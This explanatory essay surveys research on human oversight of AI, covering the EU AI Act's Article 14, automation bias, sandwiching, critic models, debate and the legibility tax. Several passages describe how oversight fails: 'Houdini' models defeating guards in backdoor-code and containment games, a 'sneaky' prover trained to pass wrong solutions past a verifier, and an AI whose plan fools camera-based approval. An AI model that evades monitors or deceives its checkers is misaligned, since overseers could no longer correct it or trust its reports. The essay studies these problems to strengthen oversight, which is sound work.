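An overseer may also need to check an AI's reasoning and goal as well as its answer. Suppose an AI draws up a new bus timetable for a city. A clerk can check that no driver is on two buses at once or works illegal hours, which takes patience but much less skill than writing the timetable. Checking the AI's reasoning is harder. If it cut two buses from route 12 because passengers will switch to route 14, only someone who knows the city can judge whether they will. The AI may also have pursued the wrong goal, such as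 minimising the average wait by cutting the night buses that hospital cleaners take to work. The timetable would then be wrong for the city even if every shift were legal and every step of the reasoning valid.

### What European law asks of overseers

Lawmakers have often responded to the risks of AI by requiring a person to watch over it. In the European Union's AI Act, this duty is in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

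- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both, but up to 20% could if the same blurred photograph misleads both people.

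None of this applies yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duty. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system's limitations, which is close to knowing its error boundary, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the warning will do little if staff have only 30 seconds per case.

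Ben Green's objection goes further. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published before the EU adopted the Act, surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and the official takes the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

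His second argument depends on his first, so it fails wherever overseers do catch errors. An agency could measure how many errors an official catches by mixing cases with known mistakes into her work. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The method works only for mistakes that somebody knows how to plant, but it would give "effectively" in Article 14 a measurable meaning.

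### Too much trust and too little

People may make mistakes even with time, money and the internet to help them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was, then read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before deciding. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its claims.

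Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, so neither group did better than the AI. On average, web research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of the whole answer each time they found support for any part of it.

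The list may have failed because many of its questions were poor. Experts thought that only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. People might also have done better without seeing the AI's answer. A group of ten people who had only the web averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. But ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers recruited them separately. A better experiment would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer before or after their research.

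Radiologists can make the opposite mistake. In experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each think that a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia. If their evidence were independent, she could multiply their odds of 7 to 3 and conclude that the chance is 84%. If both are relying on the same shadow on the X-ray, the chance is still about 70%. A radiologist can therefore ignore good advice when she disagrees with the AI and become overconfident when she agrees with it.

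The law's warning to overseers covers only one of these errors, automation bias. A radiologist who already gives the AI too little weight might respond to that warning by overruling the AI even more often.

### Questioning the AI

Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people judge AI work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. It is hard to study because nobody can mark the answers if the AI is better than everyone at the task. Researchers have dealt with this by "sandwiching", an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers using the model but without help from the experts, who then mark the results.

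In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked before answering.

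Working alone, participants got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. With the chatbot's help, they beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points and the chatbot's scores by about 10. But each task had only five participants, and the results leave out one person from each because these two scored far higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model. The researchers had reason to exclude them, since the design requires people who are worse than the model, but their scores also show how much "ordinary people" vary.

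Scoring higher than the chatbot doesn't prove that participants could tell when it was wrong. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers for certain and guesses the rest from four options. She gets 55% on her own. If the chatbot is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, and she accepts its answer whenever she doesn't know, she gets 79% without checking any of its answers.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the exam questions and found signs of this strategy. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this isn't conclusive. But if participants did gain mainly by knowing things the chatbot didn't, the gain will shrink as models learn more.

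In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions that people were unlikely to know anything about. They asked 192 participants four questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

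Half the participants had also read arguments from the AI for both possible answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of the others (73% compared with 69%), but they did better when the AI's own answer was wrong. That result matters because an overseer's job is to catch errors, and overall accuracy mostly reflects cases where the AI was right. The researchers had not planned to analyze the AI's wrong answers separately, so the result needs repeating.

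### Critics

An AI can also point out faults in another AI's work. An error in a line of code, like the factors of 8,051, can be much easier to check than to find. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write critiques of summaries. When people looked for flaws in summaries with and without these critiques, the critiques helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them.

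McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. They trained a critic model partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs, then had it review code written by a chatbot. On naturally occurring bugs, human judges preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

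The people in that study therefore contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms. This is useful, and they could often do it by checking one suspicious line without understanding the whole program. But a critic helps only with the faults it flags. If the critic misses the same kinds of fault as the model that wrote the code, the person gets no warning of them.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that training an AI to win people's approval can reward persuasive but flawed reasoning. This gives developers a practical reason to want better judges.

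The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Debaters read a story that the judge couldn't read, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it over several rounds. Software marked which of their quotations really came from the story. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

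These judges lacked information, which is different from lacking skill. A verified quotation can settle a dispute about what happened in a story, but it can't show a layperson whether a step in a proof is valid. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested more kinds of task, using weaker models in place of human judges. When the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. Because the judges were models, these results are weak evidence about people.

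Two later studies did test people without hiding a text that would settle the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a factual claim was true, then judged it again after three rounds of argument with GPT-4o in which they could ask questions. In some sessions, two copies of the model debated each other. In others, a single "consultant" argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right half the time.

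*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a study about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate.

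| Study | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultant: accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

In both studies, debate helped people and a consultant didn't. The larger gain, from 41% to 58% correct, is modest because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, and these participants could have reached 50% by giving up that belief and guessing.

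A consultant who is wrong half the time is also an easy baseline to beat. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one kept the right answer in only 49% of sessions. A real assistant would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right. Someone who always accepted the answers of a 75% accurate assistant would score higher than the judges in either study, though on different questions. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which a scalable oversight method helped human judges more than just reading the preferred answer of a modern frontier model.

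When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. An organisation could act on those judgements and handle the rest another way, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

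Debaters can also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, for example by making them longer or adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the debater was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

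The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. None of the four biases had a statistically significant effect individually. Still, a shift of this size is larger than the 7 points people gained from debates about COVID-19. If false answers benefit from such rhetoric more often than true ones, debate could lose much of its value.

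### As the gap widens

All of these experiments compare people with one AI at one time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how the chance of success changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", who oversees, and a "Houdini", who tries to defeat the oversight. Each has a rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

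1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time when the two have equal ratings, 24% when the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating stays flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general capability, and flattens again when extra capability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. The slope differs between games and between the two roles.

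Because a human overseer's ability stays about the same, the Houdini's line matters most. Suppose a person and an AI start out equal at an oversight game, and the AI then gains 400 points of general capability. If the whole gain carries over to the game, the person's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If only a quarter carries over, it falls to 36%, and if none does, it stays at 50%. A growing gap in general capability therefore need not ruin oversight, provided people can choose tasks where extra capability gives the AI little advantage.

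Engels and colleagues estimated these lines by having language models play four games against each other. They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. The whole chain fails if any link does. The last column gives the chain's success rate when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability:

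| Game | Guard's task | Houdini's rating as general capability rises | Success of the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | Rises | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated crisis | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

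Debate performs best, but a judge who chose between two debaters at random would also be right about half the time. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the questions in the debates didn't get harder as the models improved, so the better judges may have already known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating arguments.

No people played these games, so the percentages don't predict how well a human overseer would do. The model is mainly useful for showing that researchers should measure, with people, how fast the overseer's chance of success falls as the system improves at a given task. A single accuracy figure, such as the 70% for debates about COVID-19, doesn't measure that.

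### A shared picture or a dependable test

People don't always need to share a stronger AI's understanding of the world to catch its mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations even though the AI had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the AI argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. A person can look for contradictions without knowing any law or Lojban. But this test is unreliable because an AI that is consistently wrong will pass it, and Recchia and colleagues expect it to work less well on more advanced models.

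A dependable test would be far more useful than an unskilled opinion. Suppose the AI from the start of this section, which is right 75% of the time, is checked by a test that stops 95% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones. About 98% of the answers that pass will be right, whoever runs the test. When the reviewer who was right 55% of the time relied on her own judgement, 79% of the answers she approved were right. Multiplying two proposed factors to check a factorization is a test of this kind, and so is checking a proof by machine, if the formal statement is correct. Where such tests exist, proven reliability matters more than understanding, because an overseer doesn't need to understand how the AI found its answer.

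Somebody still has to decide what to test. A timetable that leaves the hospital cleaners stranded would pass the clerk's checks on drivers' hours, and the city would catch the problem only if someone knew about the cleaners and thought to ask. That person needs to share some of the AI's understanding, such as who rides the buses and when, but she doesn't need to know how to fit hundreds of shifts together. She also needs the power to reject the timetable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly defines oversight as understanding combined with the exercise of control.

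Much legal, medical and political advice cannot be reliably tested before people have to act on it. An overseer then has to judge the reasoning, so she must understand the task well enough to recognise a bad argument. Debate and critiques can direct her attention to the right step, but they left many errors in place in the experiments that tested people on unfamiliar subjects. Where such errors would be serious, people can either keep the AI's role small enough to judge its work or find ways to teach people more of what it knows.

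## Can people and a stronger AI build a shared understanding, and at what cost?

In chess, at least, people seem able to learn some concepts from a stronger AI. The evidence comes from AlphaZero, the self-taught DeepMind program on which Leela is modelled. Players have studied its games for years, but they mostly notice ideas they can already recognise. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas in the numbers AlphaZero computes as it plays, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had each held a world title.

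### From AlphaZero to the grandmasters

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Its network turns each position along the way into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rated lower, and searched for another list of numbers, v, for which

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

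where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from the other. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so v acts as a scoring rule that favours the preferred plan throughout. If AlphaZero chose the plan because it made its pieces more active, for example, v might measure activity. The researchers wanted v to have as few non-zero entries as possible, so that it would capture one idea and little else. Each v was a candidate concept.

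Many candidate concepts were useless for teaching because players already knew them or because they applied to only one position. To find teachable ones, the researchers tried teaching them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. Before training, this version chose the same move as the full-strength program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

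To check that a concept was new, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector, v, from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

Each grandmaster then solved some puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

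| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push weakened Black's king, so White could soon give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn push, White would be losing. Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but they would rarely combine the two like this.

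All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues note that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's answers. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. By the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of gains and losses have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

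Schut and colleagues reasonably call their study a proof of concept. World champions can probably learn to find some moves they used to miss. No one knows whether they then win more games, or whether a club player could learn the same ideas. It is also unclear how much of AlphaZero's understanding the players shared, because even the researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

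### New words and better teachers

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles, so they didn't have to describe the concepts, but in most fields people would need to talk about them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack. They think familiar words can mislead. For example, when researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. People would be less likely to assume this if the unit had an unfamiliar name.

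To show how this might work, Hewitt and colleagues add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. They train the list of numbers that represents the word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The training data are pairs of answers, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Afterwards, anyone can use the word in an ordinary request.

The researchers tried this with Gemma, a small model from Google. When Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always says 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses give it only about a 20% chance of finding the right one. Random guessing would give it a 69% chance after 10 tries. After the researchers taught Gemma a word for varied answers, its guesses spread out and it found the number much sooner.

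That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. To go in the opposite direction, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request, then trained a new word on the difference between the best and worst scores. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when asked for one that was extremely not "good". A user could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores. But Gemma's scores for the two kinds of answer averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured its preferences only loosely. The experiment also didn't test whether people learned what the word meant.

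Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept in the words they already have, but compare this to describing a house in full every time one wants to mention it. They also accept that having a name for a concept is different from understanding it. A concept has to be just beyond what the learner already knows, which is one reason Schut and colleagues chose world champions.

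Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want the model to do more of the teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, they describe a conversation in which a model works out what its user understands and uses that to help her understand the model. It might ask her to predict what it will do in a certain case, then choose its next example based on her mistakes. Researchers who examine a model's internals don't get this kind of help from the model.

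Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is better suited to working with cooperative models than to high-stakes checks on a model that may be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies affect what the model teaches her. One reasonable test would be whether she can predict the model's behaviour in new cases better than someone who has read a fixed explanation.

### Working out what a person has in mind

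To teach someone well, a system has to work out what that person wrongly believes. *WatChat: Explaining perplexing programs by debugging mental models* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for programmers. In JavaScript, for example, "3" − 1 gives 2, but "3" + 1 gives "31", because the plus sign joins pieces of text. A programmer who expected 4 probably thinks that plus turns text into numbers, as minus does.

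WatChat has a formal description of a programming language's rules and of ways people might get them wrong. When a programmer asks about a surprising result, it searches for mistaken rules that would explain her surprise, then explains how the real rules differ. This could prevent other bugs that the same mistake would have caused. Chandra and colleagues tested it on JavaScript and on Git, a tool for keeping track of versions of code. Its explanations had key features of those that people wrote, while a leading language model's did not. This comparison does not show whether programmers make fewer mistakes afterwards.

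CLIPS, a system by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), infers what a person is trying to do. They present it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. It combines what she does with what she says, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) · P(actions | goal) · P(words | actions, goal)

Suppose a player in a maze wants either a red gem or a blue one, and her assistant thinks the two equally likely. She walks left, which is twice as likely if she wants the red gem. Then she says "pass me that key", which is three times as likely if she wants the red gem, because the assistant is standing next to the red key. The odds that she wants the red gem are now 6 to 1, or an 86% chance. Her words alone would have given 75%, and her walk alone 67%. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given its uncertainty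 about her goal.

In two simulated settings, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V, a language model that could read images, and gave more useful help. Its judgements were close to those of human raters. Newer language models might do better than GPT-4V. WatChat and CLIPS both use the explicit model of a person that defenders of "thought partners" recommend, and both have the weakness one would expect from Sutton's "bitter lesson". Their designers had to specify the possible misconceptions or goals, which is feasible for a maze but hardly for a conversation about someone's career.

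### Common ground with current models

Ordinary chatbots can talk about almost anything, but they have to build common ground through conversation. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests this with a puzzle. A "helper" sees a pattern of four tiles and tells a "worker" how to build it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. They communicate by typing. The same four tiles appear in all four rounds, so the partners can settle on names for them. Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as helpers and half as workers. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board.

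As in earlier studies of human pairs, the teams built more patterns correctly when the helper could see the board, but they didn't improve from round to round. Human pairs who can't see each other's work usually make up for it by talking and checking more. Without a shared view, the pairs with GPT-4.1 asked for clarification and corrected each other less often than the pairs with one.

Some possible reasons appear in the logs. One person asked whether she had placed a tile correctly, and the AI replied that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next instruction. Another had to tell the AI to rotate a tile, then tell it again when the tile came back in the next puzzle. The people did most of the adapting. Some adopted the AI's ID numbers for the tiles, while the AI kept repeating full descriptions long after a short name would have been clear.

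There were only ten people in each combination of role and view, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that their findings apply to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, tested newer models, though as onlookers and not as partners. In 25 pairs of people, a guide described a route on a map and a follower drew it. For each action, participants recorded how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner had understood, and why they were doing what they did. The models had to infer these answers from the interaction so far. The table shows how often they succeeded when the guide could see the follower's drawing:

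| What the model had to infer | GPT-5.5, guides | GPT-5.5, followers | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, guides | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, followers | Share giving the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How clear the team's goal was | 41% | 72% | 48% | 75% | 57% |
| Whether the partner had understood | 37% | 75% | 51% | 76% | 71% |
| The person's own reasons | 29% | 60% | 27% | 56% | 47% |

The last column is roughly what a program would score if it always gave the most common answer. This baseline averages both roles, so the comparison is approximate, but the models seem to have done only a little better than it for followers and worse for guides. People's private reasons were the hardest to infer. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on some of the data, and it reached 81%, 84% and 65% for followers, though it did no better on guides. Some of the weakness may therefore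 come from a lack of suitable training. An AI could also ask people for reasons it can't infer, which is partly why GPT-4.1's habit of accepting what people told it is a problem.

### When a plan outlives its meaning

Partners who once understood each other can also lose that understanding over months of work. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, use "coordination continuity" to mean how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. Agents increasingly read a team's goals and plans from stored files. Suppose a team writes in March that its study is about a drug's side effects, then gradually becomes more interested in the dose. An agent that reads the old file in June will plan the wrong analysis, even though it has followed the instructions perfectly.

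Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which people and agents build a shared basis for action, act on it, drift apart, and have to rebuild it. In one of their three cases, a scientific team had an agent ask structured questions before it wrote any code. Three team members gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement nobody had noticed. But much of the discussion that settled such questions never reached the files the agent used, so colleagues who later took over the work could see what the team had decided but not why.

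People on a machine learning team thought they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. The third case, the researchers' own workspace, held 186 meeting transcripts, but its agents looked first at written goals that were sometimes out of date.

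Lindley and colleagues cite a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) that context files made agents more expensive to run and didn't generally make them more successful. Stopping to rebuild shared understanding also takes people's time, so Lindley and colleagues suggest doing it mainly at "consequential moments", when an agent is about to act on a plan that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. For example, an agent could draft an internal summary without asking, but check with someone before sending results to a regulator.

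This advice is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow it do better. Lindley and colleagues present their cases as illustrations. The cases are small, one is the researchers' own, and AI helped to analyse the data. Some drift may be harmless. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may manage long collaborations with small, approximate theories of what a partner is thinking, which they revise as they go. If so, an AI and a person may need to understand each other only well enough for the next few steps, which would take far less work than keeping every file and every belief up to date.

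### The price of a solution people can check

Making an AI's work easier to follow can also make the AI less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used school-level maths problems with known answers, a strong model called the prover, and a much weaker one called the verifier. By "legibility" they mean that reasoning is clear and easy to check. Training goes in rounds:

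1. The verifier learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the prover has to convince it in turn.

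The verifier gradually becomes harder to fool, which is meant to push the helpful prover to write solutions that even a weak checker can follow. Training a prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them. As training with the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

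The prover trained only for correct answers was still the more accurate of the two. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for checkable solutions a "legibility tax". Whether clearer solutions are worth that loss depends on how much harm an undetected error does. For example, one AI might solve 950 of 1,000 problems correctly but write solutions so hard to read that a checker catches only half of its 50 errors. Another might solve 900, with the checker catching 85% of its 100 errors. If the checker never rejects a right answer, she misses 25 of the first AI's errors and 15 of the second's. The clearer AI gives her 50 fewer right answers and 10 fewer undetected errors, so it is the better choice only if an undetected error does more than five times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is unlikely for homework but could easily be true for drug doses.

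Few later studies have measured the tax with human checkers. School maths is an unusual case, because an answer key lets researchers reward correct solutions automatically. The tax could be higher for a research proof, where a clear argument may take far longer to find than a correct one, or lower for a model that already writes well. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it might be avoided by letting one model find the best solution it can and training another to translate that solution into a form people can check. Accuracy then need not fall, but people have to be able to rely on the translation.

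### Knowledge that may not translate

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why a faithful translation may be hard to get. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault fitted with cameras. The AI predicts what the cameras will show if it carries out a plan, and people approve the plan if the diamond is still there in the predicted video. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras. The AI may have had to work out that this would happen in order to predict the video, but people would see only what looks like the diamond.

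They could train a "reporter", an added part of the AI that answers questions about the vault, using cases where people know the right answers. But a reporter that translates what the AI has worked out about the vault would do as well in training as one that predicts and repeats what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and people can't supply the right answers for those cases. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training methods that might favour the translator, and described a way each could fail.

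The AI might also predict the video using concepts so different from ours that none of them corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault", which would leave nothing to translate. Eighteenth-century chemists who thought of heat as a fluid would have had this trouble with a modern physicist. If they asked her how much of the fluid was in a cup of tea, she could tell them how warm the tea was and how fast it would cool, but no amount would be a true answer.

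Other researchers think this will be rare because capable learners tend to arrive at similar concepts. AlphaZero provides some evidence for this view. It was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text.

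Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, think the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen as machines overtake people, though it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. McGrath and colleagues looked for known human concepts, so they were unlikely to find alien ones. Huh and colleagues found that measured agreement between image and text models rose with capability, but only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were missing from human games, but could still link one of them to familiar ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. Much of what a stronger AI knows may likewise combine familiar ideas in ways people haven't tried. If so, people could learn it with effort, as the grandmasters seem to have done.

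Ordinary concepts might be enough for many safety questions. The diamond's owner needs to know whether it is still there, but not why the AI moved a guard. However, similar concepts wouldn't solve the problem of the two reporters, because an AI with exactly her concept of a diamond could still tell her what she would believe anyway. Researchers can test for this on a small scale by training a reporter on easy cases, then asking it about cases where they have secretly arranged for the evidence to mislead people. A reporter trained only to agree with people would give the wrong answer in those cases.

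## Is understanding necessary for a beneficial AI, and is it sufficient?

If people can't count on a faithful translation of what an AI knows, they could still use its track record to decide whether to rely on it. Doctors do this with metformin, the poorly understood diabetes drug that Carter cited against his own argument. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI similarly, because doctors already use many treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. In his view, careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its answers.

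### Trusting a record

Philosophers of science had already debated this question in connection with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know all the parts of it that bear on whether its result is justified. A weather forecast is opaque in this sense even to a meteorologist, who can't follow the billions of calculations behind it. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied that she can still be justified in believing the forecast if the process that produced it is reliable, a view they called "computational reliabilism".

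Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply this view to AI. On their account, a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task, meaning that it usually gives adequate results in the kinds of case where people use it. One wrong forecast doesn't make a system unreliable, but a long run of them would. They sort the evidence for reliability into three groups:

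- how well the system performs, including what kinds of error it makes and how it copes with changed conditions;
- whether it meets the scientific standards of its field, for example by predicting the disease itself and not a poor proxy for it;
- whether the people around it monitor it, dispute its results and correct it.

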